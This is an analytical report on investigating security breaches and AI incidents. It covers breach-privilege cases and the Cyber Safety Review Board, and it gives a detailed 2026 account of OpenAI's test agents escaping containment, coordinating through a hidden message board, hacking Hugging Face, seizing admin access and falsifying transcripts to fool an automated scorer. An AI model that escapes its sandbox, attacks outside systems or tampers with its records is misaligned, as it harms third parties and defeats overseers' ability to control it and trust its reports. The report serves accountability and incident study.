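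Dara Khosrowshahi became Uber's chief executive in 2017. Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely said that the hackers had downloaded nothing. When Khosrowshahi learned the truth, he fired Sullivan and made the breach public. The FTC, which had already accepted a settlement over the 2014 breach, withdrew its acceptance and drew up a new agreement that required more reporting from Uber.

A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, the crime of concealing someone else's felony. Prosecutors had agreed that summer not to charge Uber, whose new managers had disclosed the breach and cooperated. Sullivan faced up to eight years in prison, according to Baker Botts's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Conviction of Former Uber Security Chief Joseph Sullivan*. In May 2023 the trial judge sentenced him to three years' probation and 200 hours of community service,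 but warned that the next defendant in such a case should expect prison. The appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026).

### Does the conviction make security staff less candid?

In the first hours of a breach, a security chief has to decide what has happened and whom to tell, with poor information. Many people in the security industry feared that if a jury might examine those decisions six years later, security chiefs would protect themselves by writing little down and leaving every judgment to the lawyers. Engineers would then have fewer records to learn from.

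Two points in the appeal judgment give this fear some support. Sullivan argued that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC, so the jury should not have been allowed to convict him merely for staying silent. The judges did not decide whether he was right, because Uber itself admittedly had a duty to disclose and they were sure the jury must have found that he caused the company to break it. The judges also described misprision as concealing a felony "or" failing to report it. The statute says "and", so silence alone should not be enough, but a worried security officer may not want to rely on that difference in wording.

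Sullivan's crime was concealing the breach, and prosecutors did not charge him over the exposed login keys or the unencrypted data. If he had told the FTC about the hack in November 2016, Uber would probably have got a worse settlement, but there would have been nothing to prosecute him for. Cruise and Guidant also faced criminal charges over what they told a regulator.

Sullivan claimed that the agreement had retroactively made the hackers' access lawful. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that if companies could grant permission retroactively, they could also withdraw it retroactively, and honest researchers might stop looking for flaws for fear of prosecution. Criminals could also steal data and demand a bug bounty agreement as part of the ransom.

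The reply is convincing in Sullivan's case, because he misled the regulator and his chief executive. It is less reassuring for a security officer who wants to report a breach but whose superiors refuse. She may have to choose between losing her job and accepting some risk of prosecution. The interviews with breach professionals may show whether people in her position have become more guarded.

### How lawyers came to direct breach investigations

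A company that loses customers' data can expect lawsuits within days. After hackers broke into Optus, an Australian telephone company, in September 2022, two law firms announced possible claims within a week of the breach becoming public. Two regulators opened investigations on the same day in October. Anything a company writes about the cause of a breach may help both the people suing it and the regulators investigating it.

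American companies tried to keep their breach investigations secret under legal privilege, which the Supreme Court had extended to lawyers' interviews with ordinary employees in the Upjohn case. After its own breach, the retailer Target used two separate teams. One investigated so that the company could understand and respond to the breach, and Target gave that team's work to the people suing it. The other informed the company's lawyers, and in 2015 a federal court in Minnesota let Target keep most of that team's work secret.

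Companies that want a deep investigation now often hire the investigators through a law firm, as Knake, Shostack and Wheeler (2021) found in *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, a report for Harvard University's Belfer Center. Legal privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so a company still has a reason not to investigate too thoroughly.

### Three forensic reports that courts ordered disclosed

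Capital One, an American bank, signed a contract with the security firm Mandiant in 2015 to investigate any future breach. After confirming a breach in July 2019, the bank hired a law firm, and all three signed a new agreement for the same work, except that Mandiant would now report to the lawyers. Customers who were suing the bank asked for Mandiant's report, and in June 2020 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* that they could have it.

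The judge asked what the "driving force" behind the report had been. A company has to show that litigation was a real likelihood when the investigators wrote the report, and that they would not have written essentially the same report without that prospect. Nobody disputed the first point, but Capital One failed to show the second. It had paid Mandiant from business funds and later relabelled some of the payments as legal expenses. About 50 employees and four regulators had received the report, which suggested that the bank needed it for more than its defence.

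The law firm Clark Hill lost a similar dispute with a former client, Guo Wengui, whose confidential information hackers had spread. In *Guo Wengui v. Clark Hill, PLC* (2021), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia asked whether the firm's report on the attack existed "because of" expected litigation. The report would fail that test if the firm would have produced a substantially similar document without a lawsuit. Clark Hill said that, like Target, it had run two investigations. The judge found no sign that the firm's usual security contractor had ever explained the attack, and concluded that the supposedly legal investigation was the only one. The report contained pages of advice on improving security, and the firm had shared it with its IT staff and the FBI.

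Clark Hill had also refused to answer written questions about the cause of the attack. It argued that everything it understood about the attack came from its outside lawyers and the consultants they had hired. If the judge had accepted this, a company could have made everything it knew about a failure privileged by investigating only through lawyers.

Legal privilege in Australia covers a document only if legal advice or litigation was its "dominant purpose", not merely a substantial or equal one. In *Singtel Optus Pty Ltd v Robertson* (2024), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia refused Optus permission to appeal against an order to disclose a report by the consultants Deloitte on a cyberattack involving the data of up to 9.5 million customers. Optus's general counsel testified that he had wanted the report for legal advice, and nobody cross-examined him. But the chief executive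 had announced the review in a press release that did not mention legal advice. She said it would help Optus prevent another attack and might help other organisations. Justice Jonathan Beach, who first heard the case, relied heavily on those statements, as Lawyers Weekly reported in *Optus fails to keep report into cyber attack out of class action*.

The health insurer Medibank had more success with its privilege claims in 2025, but it too failed to protect three broader reports by Deloitte, according to Allens' *Mixed results in Medibank class action on privilege claims over investigation reports* (2025). Medibank sought permission to appeal the decision on those three reports.

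Courts rejected claims by Capital One, Clark Hill and Optus that reports on their data breaches were legally privileged. The courts applied different tests but for much the same reason found against all three, since each company had to find out how the hackers got in whether or not anyone sued.

These rulings help customers hold a company responsible, but they do little for other companies' security. Capital One had to give its report to the customers' lawyers under a protective order, so other banks could not read it. A careful company can also learn from the reasoning how to keep its next report secret. Capital One complained that the ruling would discourage companies from keeping investigators on call, and the judge answered that they could use a different contractor, assignment or team. In an earlier case, the credit agency Experian had kept its report privileged partly because it withheld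 the full text from its own incident response team. Companies that want to keep a report privileged may therefore withhold it from the people who most need to know how the hackers got in.

The fact that the FBI had a copy of the Clark Hill report also counted against the firm. A company that shares such a report with criminal investigators may make a civil claim against itself easier to prove.

### Adapting aviation methods

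Researchers first proposed an NTSB for computer security in 1991. In the spring of 2021, more than 70 experts discussed the idea in online sessions, and Knake and colleagues wrote up the results.

The participants began with how little anyone knows about past attacks. One shared a peer-reviewed paper on the causes of five breaches. Another, who had been an expert witness in lawsuits over one of them, said that the paper was wrong and that the true facts were not public. Hackers stole secrets from the security company RSA in 2011. Staff had signed non-disclosure agreements, so important facts took ten years to emerge, and defenders spent those years preparing for an attack they only partly understood.

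The paper called for an independent board that could learn why attacks succeeded and publish its findings. It said the board would probably need subpoena power, since few companies would cooperate fully by choice. It also called for keeping fact-finding separate from fault-finding. The lawyers at the workshop mostly cared about blame and the engineers about learning, and no participant proposed a system that served both purposes.

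Another suggestion was to collect reports of near misses, in which one safeguard fails and another works. The American aviation reporting system receives about 100,000 confidential reports of this kind a year, and staff quickly remove identifying details so that a subpoena cannot recover them. A company that stopped an attack has less to fear from a lawsuit than one that was breached, and disclosing the attack reflects better on it. In 2020 the security company Palo Alto Networks blocked an intrusion and traced it to a server running software from SolarWinds, but did not investigate further. Hackers were using that software to enter many companies and government agencies. Knake and colleagues thought that a fuller inquiry, or sharing the findings more widely, might have exposed the campaign sooner.

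Aviation is an imperfect model for investigating cyberattacks. Crashes are hard to hide, whereas a board for cyberattacks would first have to find out that an attack had happened. Pilots also share their passengers' interest in a safe flight, while a company can often survive the theft of its customers' data.

### The attacker also reads the report

The main objection to such a board is that it would be investigating adversaries who can adapt to its findings. Unlike ice on a wing, hackers can study a published account of an attack and copy it, or avoid whatever exposed the last group. An investigator also cannot easily say what would have prevented the attack, because a hacker who meets one obstacle may look for a way around it. The NTSB largely avoids this problem by giving up the lead when it suspects an intentional crime. Most of a cyber board's cases would be crimes, so it would nearly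 always be working alongside the police.

Knake and colleagues accepted that hackers would read the reports but thought defenders would gain more. Secrecy already benefits attackers, who can use one method against many victims because the victims do not share information. Hackers can also find many weaknesses on their own, such as a network with no internal barriers. The board could restrict circulation of dangerous details or put them in a classified appendix.

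This answer works best when the victim has fixed the flaw before the report comes out, and is weaker when thousands of other organisations have the same flaw and need months to repair it. The objection applies to some AI failures more than others. A detailed account of how someone persuaded a model to give instructions for a weapon could help others do the same, but a report on a care robot's damaged sensors would be little use to an attacker.

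### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board within the Department of Homeland Security by executive order in May 2021. Its members included officials from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency, and specialists from companies including Google, Verizon and Palo Alto Networks.

The board had no power to issue subpoenas, so it relied on companies agreeing to talk. Only Congress could have given it that power, and the department asked Congress to do so in 2023 without success.

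The board's members brought expertise but also conflicts of interest. Those from industry kept their jobs, so they might have to judge an employer, a customer or a competitor. The deputy chair, Heather Adkins, worked for Google, which competes with Microsoft in cloud computing. When the board examined Microsoft, Dmitri Alperovitch served as deputy chair instead. He had co-founded another Microsoft competitor, CrowdStrike, but had since left it. The government members had conflicts too. Biden's order told the board to start with the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers had entered the Department of Homeland Security's systems. The board instead reviewed a flaw in widely used software.

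### What the board learned about Microsoft

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key, a secret code that let them forge the credentials of legitimate users.

On 6 September 2023 Microsoft said publicly that the hackers had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails, after breaking into the company's network in 2021. In November Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board that this was inaccurate, because it had found no crash dump containing the key. It did not correct the public statement until 12 March 2024, after the board had asked repeatedly when it would do so. The board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), dated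 eight days later, stated that Microsoft had considered 46 theories but still did not know how or when the hackers had got the key.

For six months, security teams elsewhere had an explanation of the likely cause that Microsoft knew it could not support. A company that believed the crash dump explanation might have searched its own crash dumps and concluded that it was safe.

The board also explained why a key from 2016 still worked. Microsoft had replaced these keys by hand but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no system to warn staff that an old key was still active. Other cloud companies told the board about safeguards that Microsoft lacked, which allowed the board to call the intrusion preventable. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the attack, using a detailed log available only to customers who paid extra. The board recommended that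 cloud companies provide such logs at no extra charge.

Microsoft cooperated fully, according to the board, so the review shows that an investigator without subpoena power can sometimes learn a lot. But the case was unusual because the victims included a cabinet secretary and the American ambassador to China, and the government was a major Microsoft customer. A smaller company with a less famous victim would have had less to lose by refusing to cooperate. Publishing the review also carried little risk because Microsoft had disabled the stolen key nine months earlier.

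### The board's dismissal during the Salt Typhoon inquiry

In late 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board began investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into several American telephone companies and accessed the communications of politicians and officials. On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the Department of Homeland Security ended the membership of all its advisory committees, including the board, saying it wanted to stop the misuse of resources. The board had not yet published any findings on Salt Typhoon.

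The police and intelligence agencies could continue their work, but they had no comparable duty to tell other telephone companies or the public what had gone wrong. The NTSB is harder to stop in this way because it was created by law and has its own staff. A bill introduced in 2026 would create a new cyber board.

Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 established a Cyber Incident Review Board that examines attacks without assigning blame and can require organisations to produce documents.

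### Who may use a report of a cyberattack

Governments have tried to encourage reporting by restricting how officials may use the reports. Since 30 May 2025, the same Australian Act has required many businesses to report a ransom payment within 72 hours. Agencies may not use the report to pursue the business for most civil breaches of the law, but they may use it to investigate crimes.

The United States adopted a similar division in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Companies that run services such as power and water will have to report serious attacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), generally within 72 hours. This requirement will not take effect until CISA issues a final rule, which it postponed in 2025 until May 2026.

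Under the Act, regulators generally may not bring enforcement action using information they obtained only from such a report, but prosecutors may use that information to pursue crimes arising from the attack. If a company fails to report and CISA has to subpoena it, the company loses much of this protection, and CISA may pass its answers to a regulator or the Justice Department. This gives the company a reason to report without waiting for a subpoena, much as Kaplow and Shavell recommended.

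When an American power company reports a cyberattack, its regulator cannot simply use the report against it. California's SB 53 does not give AI developers this protection. The protection covers only the report, so a regulator that hears about the attack from a customer or a newspaper can still ask the power company for the same information.

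## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well two of its models could hack. Agents running on those models got past the barriers meant to keep them off the internet, coordinated through an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face. They obtained internal data, login credentials and private code, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

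Several investigators then examined the same events, and no safety investigator with legal powers was among them.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July | Hugging Face | Cut off the intruder's access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Disclosed the attack and said it had told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
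| 19–21 July | OpenAI | Noticed suspicious activity on its own systems, linked it to the attack and went public |
| 27–28 July | Hugging Face | Pressed OpenAI for full records and published a long technical account |
| 29 July–16 August | METR and Redwood Research | Spent six days at OpenAI |
| 3 August | Fifteen state attorneys general | Sent OpenAI a preservation letter |
| August | California | Announced a formal investigation |
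| 21 August | Alabama | Announced an investigation and a subpoena |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR | Published separate reports |
| Late September | California | Served a subpoena |
| October | The EU's AI Office | Sent OpenAI questions |
| 16 November | California | Sued OpenAI |

### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to pick out serious alarms, flagged the intrusion. The company then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It first tried commercial AI models, but their providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and within hours had a timeline, a list of the credentials the intruder had touched, and a way to tell real damage from decoys.

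These records showed what had happened inside Hugging Face's systems, but not who was running the agents or what the agents were trying to do. On 16 July the company suspected that the agents ran on either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely available model that had none. They actually ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, and OpenAI itself had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

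After OpenAI admitted its part, Hugging Face asked for the agents' complete transcripts and $100 million worth of computing power. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. The transcripts mattered more to the investigation. Hugging Face could see its data leaving, but only OpenAI's records could show which agents had read it and where they had put it.

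Hugging Face's early account was much more detailed than OpenAI's. When Hugging Face published a 23-page report in late July, OpenAI had offered seven bullet points, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). This was partly because Hugging Face had started working on the problem a week earlier.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for "radical transparency" but chose not to sue, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). That decision probably helped the two companies keep working together, but it also gave up the chance to have a court order OpenAI to produce the transcripts. The Benavides lawsuit against Tesla uncovered crash data that the police had requested but failed to get.

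### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face because it had read about the attack and wanted to know whether its own data was affected. OpenAI dates this contact to 17 July, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives 16 July, based on a timeline from a company talk at the Black Hat security conference.

On 19 July an alarm alerted OpenAI to odd activity on its own research systems. Its staff saw no connection with Hugging Face until the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two because the intruder had taken them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account in its own records.

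Each company had therefore held half of the proof. It is unclear when Hugging Face noticed the server name or whether it recognised the name as OpenAI's. If the companies had exchanged technical details on 17 July, they might have made the link three days earlier. The attack on Hugging Face was over by 17 July, but agents were still working their way into OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator access to part of them on 19 July.

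OpenAI's report is also the main source on the warnings that came before the attack:

- On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it should not have.
- On 27 June security staff traced unusual network activity to a hacking test. The staff on call advised that the test need not stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that someone or something had taken over a server that supplied software to the agents. They took it offline and made repairs.
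- On 7 July the hacking tests resumed. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these runs.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, merges two events by summarising this as OpenAI seeing models escape in late May and letting the evaluation run. OpenAI saw the May escape during other work, and decided a month later not to stop a test. This matters for assigning fault, because the people who saw the first warning may not have been the ones who dismissed the second.

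OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp in early July how significant the message board was. It conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response. But it did not explain why the staff on call thought the June test could continue, and said a review of how it responds to such incidents was still under way. Nobody outside the company has published a check of this part of its account of its own decisions.

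### Repairs, evidence and lawyers

OpenAI's emergency response shows how repairs can conflict with preserving evidence. Within days, its staff wiped and reinstalled compromised machines, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and began rebuilding a whole group of servers. They had good reason to hurry because the agents had found several ways back in. The states' preservation letter arrived two weeks later.

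Staff saved important material, including the storage of the server they took offline on 5 July, a copy of the later message board made on 20 July, and files from the outside account. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI deleted the agents' earlier messages after the July outage. Both accounts can be true if the company kept a copy before clearing the live system. By 25 July OpenAI had also stopped using the research model and moved its weights into restricted storage, so the weights, the most important piece of evidence, should still exist.

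OpenAI hired experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to assist its outside lawyers, which may help it claim legal privilege over the experts' unpublished work. But OpenAI also said publicly that it had brought in CrowdStrike to validate its findings and help improve its technology and procedures. That statement would weaken the claim. Optus lost its privilege claim in Australia partly because its chief executive had announced a similar purpose.

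### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July. Two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI fixed the period under study as 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI already using them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
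3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal it?
6. How did they work together?
7. Did the design of the test contribute?

OpenAI requested the last question. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or how well the company had investigated itself. The May warnings and the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July also fell outside the period it covered. METR could therefore explain the agents' conduct in detail but could say almost nothing about OpenAI's own conduct.

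The planned visit lasted two days. OpenAI had selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method likely to miss agents that used the message board but stayed out of the attack. In its drafts, METR noted the gaps, and OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied a much larger set, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. To check for gaps, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages, although many transcripts were missing small pieces.

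The investigators could not run the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to it either. The investigators could therefore read what the agents had done but could not rerun the situation to test why they had done it. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits that it valued at about $400,000.

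Even with these limits, METR corrected an important part of the public story. The state attorneys general had written that the agents were trying to steal an answer key, but METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work. Many had tasks that were impossible as set, because the weakness they had to exploit did not allow it. They had already worked out the answers but expected the scorer to reject any obtained the wrong way, although OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

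That finding is useful to other developers. The paper that introduced the test, ExploitGym, estimates that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. Any company using the test can check for impossible tasks before giving them to a persistent agent, whether or not a court ever decides who was responsible for the July attack.

OpenAI used its right to remove non-public information from METR's report. It let METR print only thirty of the more than one hundred verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning in the private version, so METR had to paraphrase others. OpenAI also removed some background on how the research model was trained and used. METR says nothing else important to its conclusions is missing, except where the report notes an omission.

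The pressure on wording is harder to assess, because readers cannot tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher. METR changed its report's emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI, and its concern about future invitations also influenced the drafting. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but a developer choosing whom to invite next time will also have noticed that this concern influenced the report.

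### Falsified transcripts and an AI analyst

Some of these agents had learned to tamper with their transcripts, the closest thing an AI agent has to a flight recorder. They made the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear signs of this in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, and thought the true number was probably somewhat higher.

All the falsified entries METR found were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed a single word printed "SPOOFTEST" instead. The agents wrote that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, and METR saw no sign that they were trying to fool human investigators. But a false entry would also mislead a human reader, and careful tampering would be harder to spot. Before OpenAI copied the message board, agents also had administrator access to the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that they had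 altered the messages but could not rule it out.

Hugging Face logged the intruder's actions on machines outside OpenAI's control, and METR's transcripts match Hugging Face's account of when the agents lost access. Investigators could check the two sets of records against each other, action by action, but both companies would have to hand them over.

METR's other problem was the amount of text. Many transcripts contained millions of words or word fragments, so the team had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack had used the same model. The resulting analysis was well over a thousand pages long, and the researchers could check only some of it.

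The analysing agents made mistakes that the team took some time to catch. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The first analysing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have made the incident sound too worrying, partly because other agents had approved the change.

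METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying but was not confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied. The team relied on a fallible analysis because it could have done hardly any in six days without AI help. Repeating the analysis with another developer's model would be a sensible check, since that model would be less likely to have the same blind spots. Hugging Face had already shown that a model running on an investigator's own computers could do this kind of work.

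### What the states demanded

Fifteen attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a preservation letter on 3 August. It listed eleven kinds of material to keep, including records of earlier break-ins, staff complaints about safety, and OpenAI's internal investigation of the July attack (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The attorneys general warned that a court could penalise the company for losing evidence if a lawsuit followed.

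The attorneys general relied mostly on news stories and Hugging Face's account, so their letter added few facts. They asked OpenAI to stop this kind of hacking test until it could show that it could run one safely, and demanded that it not punish employees for reporting unlawful or harmful activities. The letter did not compel OpenAI to answer questions, and one member of Congress said the company had refused to answer his.

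Alabama went further and opened its own investigation into whether OpenAI broke consumer protection law, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). The central legal issue is therefore whether the company misled or mistreated consumers, and the cause of the attack matters mainly as evidence of that.

The sixteen requests in the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) are much broader than the law behind them. OpenAI must describe the safety measures around the test, produce its records of similar incidents, and name everyone involved. If a relevant document no longer exists, the company must state who destroyed it, when and why, which could reveal what the July repairs erased.

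OpenAI may withhold privileged documents, but it must list each one with its date, author, recipients and general subject. The list would show Alabama how widely OpenAI had circulated its lawyers' reports. American judges considered how widely such reports had been circulated when they ordered Capital One and Clark Hill to disclose theirs.

Another of Alabama's requests could make staff less willing to speak up. OpenAI must identify every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. Those employees may be the state's best witnesses, and Alabama had signed the letter asking OpenAI not to retaliate against whistleblowers. But an engineer who complained privately to her manager would now be on a list her employer compiled for law enforcement. Alabama could have asked for the complaints first and the names later.

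### California's obstruction allegation and OpenAI's reply

California announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). About seven weeks later, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance that predate SB 53, the state's AI reporting law. SB 53 probably did not cover the attack.

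The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "thwarted the Attorney General's efforts to investigate these incidents" and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says the company responded to subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state has yet to prove any of these allegations.

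But OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what had happened and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. OpenAI pointed to its technical report, the outside review and its notices to affected organisations (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

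Both descriptions may be partly right. OpenAI has published a great deal about the attack on Hugging Face, but California also wanted records of the other incidents, and OpenAI did not say in its quoted reply whether it had handed them over. The correspondence between them would settle much of the dispute. Seven weeks is a short time to answer a large demand for documents, though the complaint refers to more than one subpoena and OpenAI had known of the investigation since August.

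OpenAI has called METR's work an independent report that it commissioned. The report has limited value as a defence to this lawsuit because METR's terms did not cover OpenAI's safeguards and supervision, which California alleges were inadequate.

California obtained a figure that earlier public inquiries had not produced. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's opening summary doesn't define a loss of control, so the term could cover anything from brief visits to forbidden websites to attacks on other companies. The state also alleges attacks on targets including foreign government databases that held health information.

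OpenAI had a reason to be guarded regardless of the merits of the case. It was answering Alabama, California and the European Union at about the same time, so it faced the same problem as the developer in the example with two regulators. California can now ask a judge to order disclosure, which is slower than voluntary disclosure but doesn't depend on OpenAI's willingness to cooperate. The suit seeks changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from those practices, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible.

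### Criminal liability for an agent's intrusion

Hugging Face told "law enforcement agencies" about the attack, and the fifteen attorneys general said the FBI had received a report. Neither statement shows that the FBI opened a case. There appears to be no public confirmation of a criminal investigation, but one could still exist, because the Justice Department normally does not confirm investigations before it brings charges. The known state inquiries are civil.

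If federal prosecutors took up the case, they would probably begin with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law. Its central offences apply to someone who intentionally enters a computer without permission, or who knowingly sends harmful code and intends the damage. Prosecutors could charge a company but not an AI agent, and they would usually have to attribute an employee's acts and intentions to the company. Nothing published so far shows that an employee told the agents to enter Hugging Face. The test instructions are evidence for OpenAI on this point, since METR found that they told agents to attack an assigned program through one particular weakness and warned that other methods would fail.

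Carelessness alone would not violate the Act, which punishes some reckless damage, but only by a person who meant to get into the computer. A manager who knew the barriers were weak and ran the test anyway might have been reckless about an escape without intending a break-in at another company.

In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and crashed or slowed thousands of computers. He said he had not meant to do any damage, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access. Morris had written his program to enter other people's machines, whereas OpenAI's staff had given their agents a target inside a test.

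Prosecutors might argue that OpenAI's staff were willfully blind to what was happening. American law can treat a person as knowing a fact if she believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. The warnings between May and July, and especially the decision to resume testing two days after staff found a compromised server, give this argument some support. But most of what the staff are known to have seen involved OpenAI's own systems, and they had tried to repair the weakness before restarting. Messages in which employees predicted a break-in outside OpenAI's systems would make the case much stronger. Only an investigator who can compel documents is likely to find such messages, if they exist.

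The agents' transcripts contain evidence that prosecutors of human hackers seldom get. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, then joined because they thought it would help the group. If a person had written that, it would be powerful evidence of intent. But the transcripts record the reasoning of software, and they may even help OpenAI by suggesting that the agents knew they were departing from their instructions.

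Civil claims avoid much of this difficulty. California argues that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions, so the state does not have to show that anyone wanted Hugging Face attacked. Hugging Face could have sued for negligence on similar grounds. A civil claim under the hacking law would have been harder, because that law excludes claims for negligent software design.

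A company can also face criminal charges for misleading regulators after the event, as Cruise and Guidant did. California alleges that OpenAI withheld information, which is different from accusing it of lying, and courts usually respond to an incomplete answer by ordering the company to complete it.

### Questions nobody has answered

The investigators have established the order of events and much of the agents' reasoning, but they know less about the people involved. OpenAI has not publicly said why its staff let the June test continue, who approved the restart on 7 July, or what those people knew about the earlier escapes. Alabama's subpoena covers these points, but an attorney general may keep the answers confidential while an investigation continues.

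It is also unclear how common such behaviour is. METR's terms excluded the question, and California says that OpenAI would not provide the details behind the figure of 80. Without those details, other developers cannot tell whether to prepare for a rare combination of failures or for something their own agents already do in smaller ways.

The most valuable question for safety is how the research model came to behave as it did. OpenAI says it trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that some of this training happened while agents had an unintended message board and internet access. Either the training goals or the unintended access could have taught the model to look for other agents and break rules with them. To separate their effects, researchers would have to train and test versions of the model with one of the two removed, or at least run the original under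 controlled conditions. The attorneys general could ask a court for access to the stored model, but would need people with METR's skills to use it.

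## Criminal and regulatory inquiries into chatbots and image generators

Someone who asks a chatbot about guns before a shooting, or uses an image generator to undress a person in a photograph, has chosen to do harm, whereas no user told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. Investigators must then decide how much of the user's harm to attribute to the company, and their main evidence is often a private conversation.

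### Florida's criminal and civil cases against OpenAI

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there, with murder. His trial was due to begin on 19 October 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026).

Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT became public about a year after the shooting. On 21 April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI. He said prosecutors who had read the chats told him that if a person had given the same answers, they would charge that person with murder.

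Florida treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as equally responsible for it, as the Florida Attorney General's Office explained in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. But the helper must normally have intended the crime to happen. Uthmeier spoke of employees who might have known that such attacks were possible, which falls far short of intending one. He acknowledged that he was not certain OpenAI could be criminally liable.

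The subpoena was mostly about people and rules. Prosecutors demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten themselves or others, and on when to contact the police. They also wanted organisation charts for three dates, a list of everyone working on ChatGPT, and the company's public statements about the shooting. The published list of demands does not include the model Ikner used, its safety tests, or any record of whether OpenAI's systems had flagged his messages. An engineer would need this information to start working on how to prevent a similar case, although prosecutors can start looking for a responsible manager without it.

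OpenAI says it gave the police information about Ikner's account on its own initiative after the shooting and is still cooperating (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). Its spokeswoman said this on the day Uthmeier announced the subpoena, so her statement does not show what OpenAI later produced in response.

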